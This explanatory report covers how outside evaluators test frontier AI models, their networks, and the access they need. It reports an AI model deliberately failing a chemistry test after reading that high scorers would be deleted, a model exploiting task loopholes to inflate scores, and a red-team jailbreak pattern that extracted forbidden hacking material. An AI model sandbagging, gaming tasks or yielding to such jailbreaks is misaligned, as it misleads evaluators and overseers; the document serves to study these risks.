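# Third-party evaluation of AI systems by independent evaluators and their networks

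## What is third-party evaluation of AI, and why involve many evaluators?

Third-party evaluation of AI is the testing of AI models, and of the companies that build them, by people outside those companies. The models are mostly large general-purpose ones, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model's developer, the company that trains it, tests it before release and usually publishes some of the results in a document called a system card. Outside testers include nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, commercial security firms, university groups, and volunteers who try things on the public version and write up what they find.

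Third-party evaluation of AI is still new. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judged that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and that most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the first assessment from inside a leading developer was METR's pilot in March 2026.

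### From a prompt to a score

At its simplest, an evaluation is a set of tasks for a model and a way to score its responses. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Following a single test item through the guide's steps shows how many choices go into one score.

Say an evaluator wants to know how well a model answers graduate-level science questions. They take a question from a public collection (a benchmark) and put it into a prompt with instructions and a required answer format. They choose settings, such as how much the model reasons before it answers and how much randomness goes into its wording, and then run the model. If the question was multiple-choice, a short program compares the answer with the key. If it was open-ended, the answer has to be marked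 against a rubric, which lists what a correct or partly correct answer must contain. A second language model often does the marking, and the evaluator should check a sample of its marks against human ones.

One answer settles little, because the same model can reply differently to the same prompt. So the evaluator asks several times, and then has to decide how to combine the tries. Suppose the model gets this question right one time in five, and each try is independent. Over five tries:

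- the average score is 20%
- the chance that at least one try is right is about 67%
- the chance that at least three are right is about 6%.

All three are legitimate. The first describes typical use, the second suits an attacker who can keep trying until one attempt works, and the third suits a user who needs reliability. A reader who sees only "the score" can't tell which of the three it is.

The score also depends on how hard the evaluator tried to draw out what the model can do. This work, called elicitation, can involve rewording prompts, allowing more reasoning, training the model further or getting round the safeguards that make it refuse. For tasks with many steps, the evaluator also needs a scaffold (some developers call it a harness), which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop to work in. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*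 (2026) cites hacking tests by the AI Security Institute in which giving the model a text budget ten times larger improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the result was a lower bound on the model's ability.

Elicitation can also make a model's score too high when evaluators refine their prompts on the same questions they later report results for. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore suggests using a handful of items for exploring and 70–80% for tuning, and keeping the rest unseen until the final run.

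The model an evaluator tests may also differ from the one that is released. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and outside evaluators who test before a release often get an early one. Their findings apply to the released version only to the extent that the two behave alike.

In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail, adapting as they go rather than following a fixed list of questions. This tests robustness, meaning how well the model keeps behaving as intended under attack, unusual inputs or changed conditions. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes two styles. In one, experts work through the defined steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime. In the other, they start from a broad goal, like "make a lot of money", and see how far the model gets. Red teaming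 takes so much human effort that testers usually try each scenario only once, but it can find things a question list would miss. OpenAI reports that when the institute's experts attacked GPT-5.5, they found a single pattern that got forbidden hacking material out of the model across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built a scaffold that applied the pattern automatically.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

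People use "evaluation", "verification" and "assessment" loosely, but the differences matter when a company says that outsiders have checked its model. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Verification is the narrower task of confirming whether a specific claim is true, and "assessment" covers both. For example, an outsider who checks a developer's figure for the computing power used in training is verifying, while one who measures how often the model helps with a cyberattack is evaluating.

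An audit is a more formal kind of assessment, in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues want audits of leading AI developers to rest on deep access to non-public information. They wrote that no audit fully met this description as of December 2025. The closest example they cited was METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic, which they counted among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

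The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that people disagree about what "evaluation" and "audit" mean. Some limit evaluation to tests of the model, while others include its effects on users and society. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) warns that without shared standards, a claim that a system has been audited is hard to verify and may do harm. A good evaluation result also doesn't certify that a system is safe. After its first year of testing, the AI Security Institute thought the science was too immature for that.

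### First, second and third parties

A developer that tests its own model is the first party, a contractor that tests it on the developer's behalf is the second party, and an evaluator independent of the developer is a third party. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, ties that independence to a lack of "commercial and contractual entanglement" with developers.

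By that test, much of what people call third-party evaluation is borderline. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's report on the earlier model o1 both went through this review. But one of the contract clauses that OpenAI published exempts non-commercial research on versions already available to the public. So a team might be close to a second party when it tests an unreleased checkpoint under contract, and plainly a third party when it later runs the same tests on the released product on its own account.

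Developers can also act as third-party evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have tested each other's models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected 248 sources published after models' release. In 20 of them, a developer reported results for both its own model and other companies' models. The researchers had to label each of those sources first-party for the results on the developer's own model and third-party for the rest.

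The label therefore applies to a particular engagement rather than to an organisation. Everyday usage is looser than the Californian test. In everyday usage, a third-party evaluator is any person or body, paid or unpaid, that is outside the developer and not under its control. The terms of the contract are a separate thing to check.

### The case for outsiders

At a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, criticized a standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Self-testing can go wrong even when nobody cheats. Brundage and colleagues note that commercial deadlines put pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early, and that close-knit teams can fall into groupthink.

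Bommasani and colleagues credit outside evaluation with three strengths: scale, diversity and independence. Thousands of people are willing to look for risks, far more than any company could employ or contract. Developers' staff often differ greatly from the people AI harms most, and people from other places and professions notice different things. Independence makes the findings easier to believe. But a single evaluation may not have all three strengths. A specialist team that signs a contract to see an unreleased model gives up some independence, while a crowd of independent volunteers sees only the public product.

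Involving many evaluators also adds expertise that AI developers may not have. A software company does not normally employ many virologists, and state bodies can contribute national security knowledge that private companies lack.

Some evidence suggests that outside evaluators add to what developers do themselves. Tests before release by the UK institute and its American counterpart found safety problems that developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues. Reuel and colleagues scored published evaluations of social impacts, such as bias, privacy and environmental cost, from 0 to 3 for how much detail they gave. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party ones 2.64. This gap probably overstates the difference, because the researchers searched for third-party papers on these specific subjects and kept only peer-reviewed ones, while a developer's report scored zero on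 any subject it skipped. The scale also measures how fully a test is reported, not how good the test is.

The same study shows that only a developer can say with authority where its training data came from, what its computing cost, or how it treats the workers who label data and moderate content. Only 8% of developers' reports covered that labour, and third parties could add almost no information about it.

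Sometimes only the developer has the equipment to run an evaluation. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders could have run that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results instead, and changed the procedure after their comments. Such a review is a meaningful check, though weaker than an independent experiment.

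Outside evaluation also takes money and time. Brundage and colleagues concede that if only some companies submit to it, the responsible ones bear that burden while the public stays exposed to risks from the rest.

### Why more than one

None of this yet explains why there should be many evaluators. One excellent independent institute would answer most of the complaints about self-grading.

A single evaluator could not run every kind of test, however. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. These tests need different people and equipment. Evaluators also need to know different languages and cultures, because what counts as hateful or offensive varies from place to place. An employee of one developer told Reuel and colleagues that sensitive content becomes easier to define and measure once the cultural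 background is fixed. A test written in London and translated into Swahili may still measure what people in London find offensive. The International Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including Kenya, Japan, Korea and Singapore.

Evaluators can also catch one another's mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, lists independence of method among the benefits of outside assessment, because a flaw in one method is less likely to explain a conclusion that two teams reached using different methods. Repeating the same test is useful too. One cloud provider may serve a degraded version of a model that works normally on another, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores, which is possible only if someone has already published them.

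An evaluator who works with several companies can compare them, too, and can carry a good safeguard from one to the next.

Adding more evaluators does not by itself widen the range of AI systems that get tested. Reuel and colleagues found that third-party attention was concentrated on American models, followed by Chinese ones, and they attribute this mainly to popularity. If evaluators choose which systems to test, adding more of them may only produce more tests of the same few popular systems.

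### The costs of many evaluators

The most obvious drawback of using many evaluators is duplicated work. When two teams run the same public benchmark in the same way, the second run adds little beyond a check for faults, and few outside evaluators can easily afford that waste. Work is also duplicated after a flaw is found. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers who must report a single flaw separately to every company it affects.

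Leaks are a more serious worry. Testing for biological or hacking skills may require an unreleased model with some of its safeguards removed, and each additional team with access increases the risk that secrets or attack methods will leak. Test questions can leak too, and once they reach a developer's training data, later models can score well from memory. Canada's AI safety institute, in a piece summarised by the AI Security Institute, recommends being open about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding dangerous datasets and details of attacks. Evaluators can also divide the work so that each sees only part of a developer's operations. This limits the damage from a leak but risks leaving no outside evaluator with a complete view.

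Finally, evaluators will disagree, often for mundane reasons such as different scoring rules. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours, at a set level of reliability. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting loopholes in the tasks, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Two evaluators with different rules about loopholes could publish estimates that far apart from the same runs, and a company could quote whichever it preferred. Disagreement is useful only if each evaluator publishes enough about its set-up for others to trace the cause.

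These drawbacks are the reason to distinguish distributed evaluation from evaluation by a crowd. Evaluation is distributed when evaluators divide the work among themselves and share methods, tools or findings. They may share only a little, as when two institutes agree on a procedure or both use Inspect, the free testing software that the AI Security Institute built. In the closest form of collaboration, which Brundage and colleagues call a consortium, two or more organisations carry out an audit jointly and none of them leads.

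## How is outside evaluation organised, and which networks exist?

Most outside tests of unreleased AI models happen because particular parties agree to them, as nobody assigns evaluators to models. The terms of each agreement determine who picks the evaluator, who pays, who owns the tests and who may publish, all of which affect how far a reader can rely on the result. The table shows the usual terms for five common arrangements, though individual contracts vary.

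| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who owns the tests | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer engages an assessor | The developer | The developer, or the assessor's donors | The assessor, unless it is checking the developer's own tests | The assessor, often after the developer's review |
| A government institute tests by agreement | The institute and the developer together | Taxpayers | Mostly the institute | Both, within the agreement |
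| Several institutes run one protocol | The institutes themselves | Their governments | The lead institutes, with additions from others | All of them, in a joint report |
| An industry body sets shared practice | Each developer | Each developer; member companies support the body | Developer or assessor, case by case | Whoever the contract allows |
| A forum of evaluators sets terms | Each developer, ideally from evaluators who meet the terms | Developers or donors, but never depending on the findings | The evaluator | The evaluator, after limited redaction |

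Only the first three arrangements produce test results. An industry body or a forum of evaluators instead writes guidance on how testing should work, and developers and evaluators choose how much of it to apply.

### Developers and the Frontier Model Forum

An outsider who wants to test an unreleased model normally needs an invitation from its developer. Such invitations are becoming more common. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third-party evaluators. Developers still largely control which outsiders see a model before its release, although government institutes and volunteers test models as well. The Federation of American Scientists therefore overstates the problem when it objects, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), that safety claims about AI rest entirely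 on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies selected.

A developer doesn't always pay the assessor it picks. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and says these companies provided access and an allowance of model use, among other things. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco, may charge developers for evaluations but had not yet done so when it last updated the policy. Free access is still valuable to an evaluator, and a company can withdraw it.

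AI developers have their own association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum is a nonprofit with industry support. Its mandates are to identify good practice, advance research and help organisations share information, and do not include testing its members' models.

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published a report on how its members use third-party assessments. The report distinguishes three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

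In confirmation, the assessor checks work the developer has already done. The simplest way is to rerun the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring, which is most useful when a result is surprising or falls just short of a danger threshold. An assessor can also review a test's design without running it, for example by asking whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to carry out real attacks or only the ability to solve puzzles. Or the assessor can check the whole argument from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe enough to release, looking for weak steps such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

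For robustness, assessors bring their own methods or attack the model's safeguards. In supplementation, an outside expert instead helps the developer build or run its internal tests. A virologist who designs a test for a company's own use may greatly improve the test, but the company still runs it and interprets the result.

Each kind of check misses something. An assessor who reruns a badly designed test will get the same misleading answer. A review of the design can't find faults that appear only when the test runs. A review of the argument depends on documents that describe how the safeguards should work rather than how they behave under stress. The Forum acknowledges the last two limits and suggests that developers combine several kinds of assessment.

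A bigger problem is that the developer decides when assessors come in and how deeply they look. The Forum thinks some targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while a model near one might also need testing by independent methods. But the developer has usually used its own tests to work out how near the model is to a threshold. If those tests understate the model's capabilities, the model gets the lighter outside check when it needed the heavier one.

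The Forum also stretches the idea of third-party work to include open-ended assessments by a company's own staff, if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. Such staff may catch mistakes, but they still work for the developer. The report is not binding and mainly describes what members do or are considering. It leaves out audits and legal compliance.

### Government institutes, and testing by delegation

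A government institute usually needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model, even though it doesn't need the developer's money. The developer may also supply some of the test material. In the attack on GPT-5.5 described earlier, the UK institute used malicious requests that OpenAI had provided.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models, builds testing software and coordinates the International Network. Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST (2026), CAISI works on measurement methods with industry and scientists, has released draft best practices on automated benchmarks for public comment, and will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the International Network. NIST has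 also renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with the agency, the NIST AI Consortium. It has six task groups on measurement and evaluation and a new emphasis on innovation and adoption.

Governments can also delegate the testing. The US institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, did this in an agreement with Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. The agreement more likely dates from early 2025 than from 2024, the year some accounts give, because Scale AI's announcement mentions Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark from January 2025.

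Under the plan Scale AI described, the US institute and Scale's research lab would design tests together, in subjects that might include mathematics, reasoning and coding. A developer of any size could then come to Scale for testing and choose whether to share the results with the institute and its counterparts abroad. The government would save the cost of building its own testing infrastructure, and a developer would need to test only once instead of separately in each country.

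The plan had two weaknesses. Because sharing was optional, developers could withhold bad results and give the government a misleadingly favourable picture. The contractor, Scale, also had commercial interests. In June 2025 Meta, a potential user of the service, bought a 49% stake in Scale and hired its chief executive. Scale had promised further details within weeks of the announcement and hoped to set up similar programmes with other countries. It is unclear whether any developer ever used the service.

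### The International Network

Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. By July 2025 it had run three joint testing exercises, in which institutes from different countries followed a common protocol.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and the UK became coordinator. Since early 2025, the British and American institutes, the Network and NIST's consortium have all dropped the word "safety" from their names.

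The Network has changed its work as well as its name, and now mainly publishes statements of good practice. As of October 2026, researchers had found no joint exercise published since the one in July 2025.

In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out eight points of agreement. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, estimate their uncertainty, check for faults (by reading transcripts, for instance), and consider how models behave in different languages and cultures. They should report each evaluation separately and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.

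The five open questions show more about where members and industry differ. One is whether every evaluation needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how what it measures could lead to real harm. A test of whether a model can name dangerous pathogens, for example, matters more if naming them is an obstacle for an attacker. Some evaluators want such a theory before they test, while others pointed out that plenty of useful measurement isn't aimed at a particular harm. Participants also did not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be. The other three questions were what to prioritise, what to keep secret, and how to test a complete product rather than just the model inside it.

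UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises answers that three institutes have since published. France's institute advises evaluators with little time or money to ask first what decision the result will inform and what result would change it, then to run a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. Singapore's institute recommends testing complete systems in realistic environments and measuring how they reached an outcome as well as the outcome itself. Canada's institute contributed the advice on selective disclosure described earlier. These are the views of individual institutes, not positions that all ten members have adopted.

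In July 2026 the members met again, in Seoul, and completed their first best-practice document, the guide to automated evaluation that we used above to follow a test item from prompt to score. More guidance is planned, particularly on AI agents.

The Network is clearly useful as a source of common methods, since evaluators anywhere can download its guide and follow it. But the guide is only advice, which each evaluator can choose whether to apply. The Network also does not include China, although Chinese models attract more third-party attention than those of any country except the US.

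### The AI Evaluator Forum

Evaluators outside government have formed their own group, the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The Forum launched publicly in San Diego in December 2025, apparently in the same week as the Network's meeting there. According to the launch notice, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, speakers included staff of METR, the research organisation RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio, and AVERI, an institute that works on verifying AI companies' claims. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance and a former acting director of CAISI, was also listed as a speaker.

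The AI Evaluator Forum launched with AEF-1, a standard for the access, independence and transparency that a third-party assessment needs. Its second major product was *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a September 2026 open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. More than 100 people had signed the letter when it came out, and Transluce later counted over 200.

One of the letter's conditions is that each leading developer bring in several evaluation organisations to cover different risks, and let them tell others where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. Under an ordinary contract between one developer and one assessor, such disagreements may never become known.

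The Forum can't make a developer accept any of this. The letter cites early adoption of AEF-1, but its three examples are from Transluce, METR and SecureBio, all of which had speakers at the launch. A developer agreeing to the terms with an evaluator outside this group would be a better sign of influence.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) questions how separate the Forum's members are. He counts twelve organisations and finds the same people and funders recurring among them. For instance, a METR board member was also a founding adviser to Transluce. The chief executive of Guidelight, another evaluation group, used to advise OpenAI and later worked for a charity that funds AI safety work. Bak-Coleman traces much of this overlap to money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI, but he exempts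 some members, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

None of this shows that any evaluator changed a finding, and Bak-Coleman says his concern is the structure and how the public will see it. But the overlap weakens one argument for having many evaluators. If twelve organisations share funders, former colleagues and assumptions about which risks matter, they may all miss the same thing, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among twelve unconnected groups would be. Bringing in different members might help as much as finding different funders.

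Under some proposals, developers would not choose their own evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a clearinghouse that would handle accreditation and funding. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) considers how to separate the party that pays from the one that evaluates.

### MLCommons and the AI Verify Foundation

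Anyone with access to a model can run a public test on it, so nobody has to pick the evaluator. Two organisations specialise in tests and tools of this kind.

MLCommons is an engineering consortium of companies and academics, launched in 2020 and best known for MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and software. It also works on safety benchmarks and helps write international standards. According to MLCommons, two standards on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. The first covers testing techniques over the whole life of an AI system, and the second covers how to analyse whether a system meets its requirements. The consortium is now contributing to a third, 42119-8, on what makes a good benchmark. It knows the subject well, but it also has an interest in what the standard requires, because its own benchmarks will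 have to meet it.

Singapore's government set up the AI Verify Foundation in 2023 to develop open-source testing tools with companies and other users. In the Foundation's *What our general members say*, some members expect the tools to make it quicker and cheaper to show that a product meets a design standard, and one calls third-party test labs essential. Singapore's institute has also used the Foundation's Moonshot toolkit for government testing in two of the International Network's joint exercises.

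MLCommons and the Foundation announced in May 2024 that they had agreed to work together on a common baseline for testing the safety of generative AI, for developers, buyers and policymakers across languages and cultures (MLCommons, 2024). A common baseline makes products easier to compare, but it doesn't guarantee an outside evaluator, since a developer can run a public benchmark on its own model.

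A smaller coalition, EvalEval, studies the tests themselves. Its hosts are the AI company Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI. Its members examine how researchers document evaluations and which kinds of harm receive too little testing.

These networks overlap a good deal. METR, for example, works with five developers, belongs to NIST's consortium, partners with the UK institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Because of this overlap, evaluators can use methods from one setting in another, but several seemingly separate arrangements may depend on the same few dozen specialists.

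### Who has the means to evaluate?

All these arrangements assume an evaluator with staff, computing power and a model to test. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examine what happens to evaluators who lack some of these, mainly in Africa. They count an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report without undue influence, can run and repeat the tests, and can keep the work going over time. A team that is free to publish its findings could therefore still fail the definition if its computing credits are about to run out.

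Their framework, PAAI, is named after its four criteria: power, access, adequacy and independence. Power is about who controls the evaluation. Access covers the terms on which an evaluator can use models and computers, such as how long the permission lasts and who can end it. Adequacy is about whether the test is rigorous enough and suits the place it is meant to describe. Independence is about whether the evaluator can choose what to test, publish the results and continue without anyone's approval.

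The researchers divide power into two parts. Design authority is control over what the test measures and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access on which the test depends. Combining the two gives four situations:

| | The evaluator controls the infrastructure | Others control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **The evaluator designs the test** | Constrained independence | Dependent innovation |
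| **Others design the test** | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration |

The first kind of independence is "constrained" because money or staff may still limit it. In an extractive collaboration, local people supply data, translation or other labour for someone else's evaluation.

Adan and colleagues searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 closely and kept the 12 projects documented well enough to analyse. Three researchers classified the projects separately, then discussed and settled their differences.

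One of the extractive cases was a study of fetal ultrasound led from Barcelona. Hospitals in Egypt, Uganda, Ghana, Malawi and Algeria collected scans from 120 patients, and ten co-authors from African institutions received credit for gathering the images. The paper records no African role in the design or analysis. A lack of expensive hardware can't explain this, because the whole study ran on a single consumer graphics card. The researchers thought the African sites lacked a mixture of expertise, institutional support and authority over the work.

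Uhura, a benchmark from the African research community Masakhane, is an example of dependent innovation. Masakhane created it by translating two English question sets into six African languages, then tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic through the companies' online services. OpenAI gave free credits, and several co-authors worked there. The team could publish, but it saw only the models' inputs and outputs, and either company could have ended its access. Support for another benchmark, IrokoBench, came from five short-term sources, each of which required a separate application.

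Only two projects reached what the researchers call high independence. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, studied speech recognition using about 20 hours on high-end processors, paid for by a foundation grant. South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 labelled tweets in five languages, on university computers and some paid cloud services. They had no dedicated funding and relied on volunteers to label the tweets. Both projects were far smaller than a test of a leading general-purpose model, but they show that some useful evaluation is cheap.

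Across the twelve projects, teams that controlled only the design were never more than partly independent. The researchers concede that this is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The result also depends on how they classified resources. They count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long as it lasts, but free credits from a cloud company as only partly its own, because the company can take them back.

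A team can be highly independent in this sense without being a third party. Sunbird trained the models it evaluated, which makes it a first party. The framework measures whether a team controls the means of evaluation. Adan and colleagues say that the team's distance from the developer is a separate matter.

The terms of these projects' support make it hard to follow a model over time. None of the access programmes renews automatically, and none of the commercial ones publishes its rules on what researchers may publish. Five of the projects benchmarked what models can do, but none of the five documents access to a proprietary model before its release, so their evidence about such models came too late to influence the release decision. None of the twelve projects reports having all three of a permanent team, dedicated computers and several years of secure work. Kenya's AI Safety Institute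 came closest, with a team and a multi-year mandate but no public record of dedicated computing power.

Poverty is an obvious explanation for this, so the researchers also looked at the International Network's three joint exercises, where most participants are rich. They recorded what each institute did, in 29 entries. In every exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models. Singapore and the UK led and ran tests in all three, while Canada and Kenya have no recorded run in any.

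Kenya's role grew over time. In the second exercise, its staff marked model responses in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. By the third, they had built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them using its own framework. Of the four non-lead institutes that contributed substantially to the design of the third exercise, only Kenya's didn't also run models.

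Access to the models can't be the whole explanation. In the second exercise's multilingual tests, Singapore used Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, whose weights anyone can download, so an institute with enough computing power could have run them without asking either developer for special access.

Automated scoring in the third exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belongs to the Network, and Kenya had no control over the scoring. Adan and colleagues argue that the people best placed to notice a bad score in Kiswahili had little say over the tool that produced it. They don't claim that the division of labour caused the errors.

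The researchers conclude that more resources on the same terms wouldn't be enough, because what is missing is control. The evidence is suggestive but limited. It comes entirely from public documents, which may describe the leads' work more fully than everyone else's, and "no recorded run" may mean only that nobody wrote it down. Canada, a wealthy country, has nearly the same record as Kenya, and either country's institute might have chosen to specialise in language work. The researchers plan interviews to find out. Two of the joint exercises also appear among the twelve African cases, so the second half of the study is not a fully independent check on the first.

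As a remedy, they propose that every participant in a joint exercise should lead the work on at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and should get direct access to models and computing power. The terms should be in writing and last several years, and participants should be free to publish separately and to keep using the tools they helped build. By these standards, Kenya's role in the third exercise was partly adequate on design, fit to local risks and freedom to continue, but it failed on infrastructure. The public record doesn't show how long Kenya's access lasted or whether Kenya could renew it.

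When one institute runs every model on one platform, differences between languages are less likely to come from differences in set-up. If ten institutes each had direct access and used their own set-ups, they would lose some of that consistency. As a compromise, the lead could run the common tests and each participant could rerun its own language's share. This would give Kenya a working test system and Singapore a check on its results.

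## How much access does an evaluator need?

The access an evaluator needs depends on what the evaluator hopes to claim. One transcript of a model writing working attack code proves that the model can write it, and an ordinary user account may be enough to get one. Showing that a model can't do something is much harder. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, but it may also have refused, recognised the test and held back, or been given a poor prompt. Most kinds of deeper access are useful because they help rule out one of these other explanations.

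### What each kind of access adds

With black-box access, an evaluator learns what a model does on the inputs they try, so they can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it, while an attacker who asks 5,000 times will almost certainly get it.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An evaluator who can read the raw text can look for the reason behind an answer. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 model found a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have concluded that o3 was bad at chemistry. But this check depends on the reasoning staying readable.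 In September, Fortune (2026) reported worries that a new architecture in OpenAI's Astra model would make its reasoning harder to follow. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had limited its use of the technique for that reason.

Evaluators can use a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, to find out what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Without this version, they may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. The AI Security Institute wants both this version and the one due for release, and the ability to turn the safeguards on and off, because it needs to measure the danger and test whether the safeguards contain it.

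Fine-tuning access lets an evaluator train the model further on their own examples and see whether this reveals hidden or neglected abilities. Without it, the evaluator may mistake the effects of poor prompting for limits of the model. Fine-tuning access is especially important for models that customers can fine-tune themselves.

White-box access lets an evaluator inspect the model's internals, chiefly its activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. The evaluator can look for signs of deception behind a harmless answer, or change the activations and see how this affects the model's behaviour. Without this access, they can miss backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) and knowledge that training has suppressed but not removed. "Grey-box" access falls between black-box and white-box access, and can include the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next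 word. An evaluator who knows the wording of a dangerous answer can use these probabilities to estimate how likely the model is to give it, without asking the same question thousands of times.

Earlier checkpoints help show when a behaviour appeared and whether training encouraged it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught some recent incidents, including one involving Hugging Face, because the problems arose much earlier in development. Companies also use models internally before release, so an evaluator who sees only the final version may begin testing after the riskiest period.

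An evaluator with access to internal documents can check whether their results match the developer's own and whether the company publishes only favourable results. Even limited disclosure can help. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, though METR would have needed the full reports to check this. Documents can also reveal what an evaluator didn't test. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", where auditors establish that a company's flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier internal model.

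Staff interviews show whether people follow the documents. For example, a release checklist may look thorough even though staff fill it in after the release decision. Technical staff can also tell an evaluator how to get the best performance out of a model, and the AI Security Institute asks for regular conversations with them before and during testing.

Evaluators also need time to use their access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) says that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or rerun tests that broke. They may then attribute a fault in the test to the model. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. By contrast, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four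 months inside OpenAI. To gain time, the AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on a similar model that is ready earlier, but this has the same drawback as testing an early checkpoint.

### Access Levels: what the evaluator sees

Developers and evaluators have often described access loosely, so "we gave outside experts access" could mean very different things. Charnock and colleagues propose a common vocabulary that distinguishes access to the model, information about the model, and time. They combine these into three Access Levels and match the levels to standards in the EU's code of practice.

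| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Black-box queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw chains of thought, safety filters on or off | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over sampling, and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, custom training methods and the filters themselves |
| **Information** | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Adds detailed test methods and the settings used in deployment | Adds full internal test reports, contents of datasets and scaffold design |
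| **Time** | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
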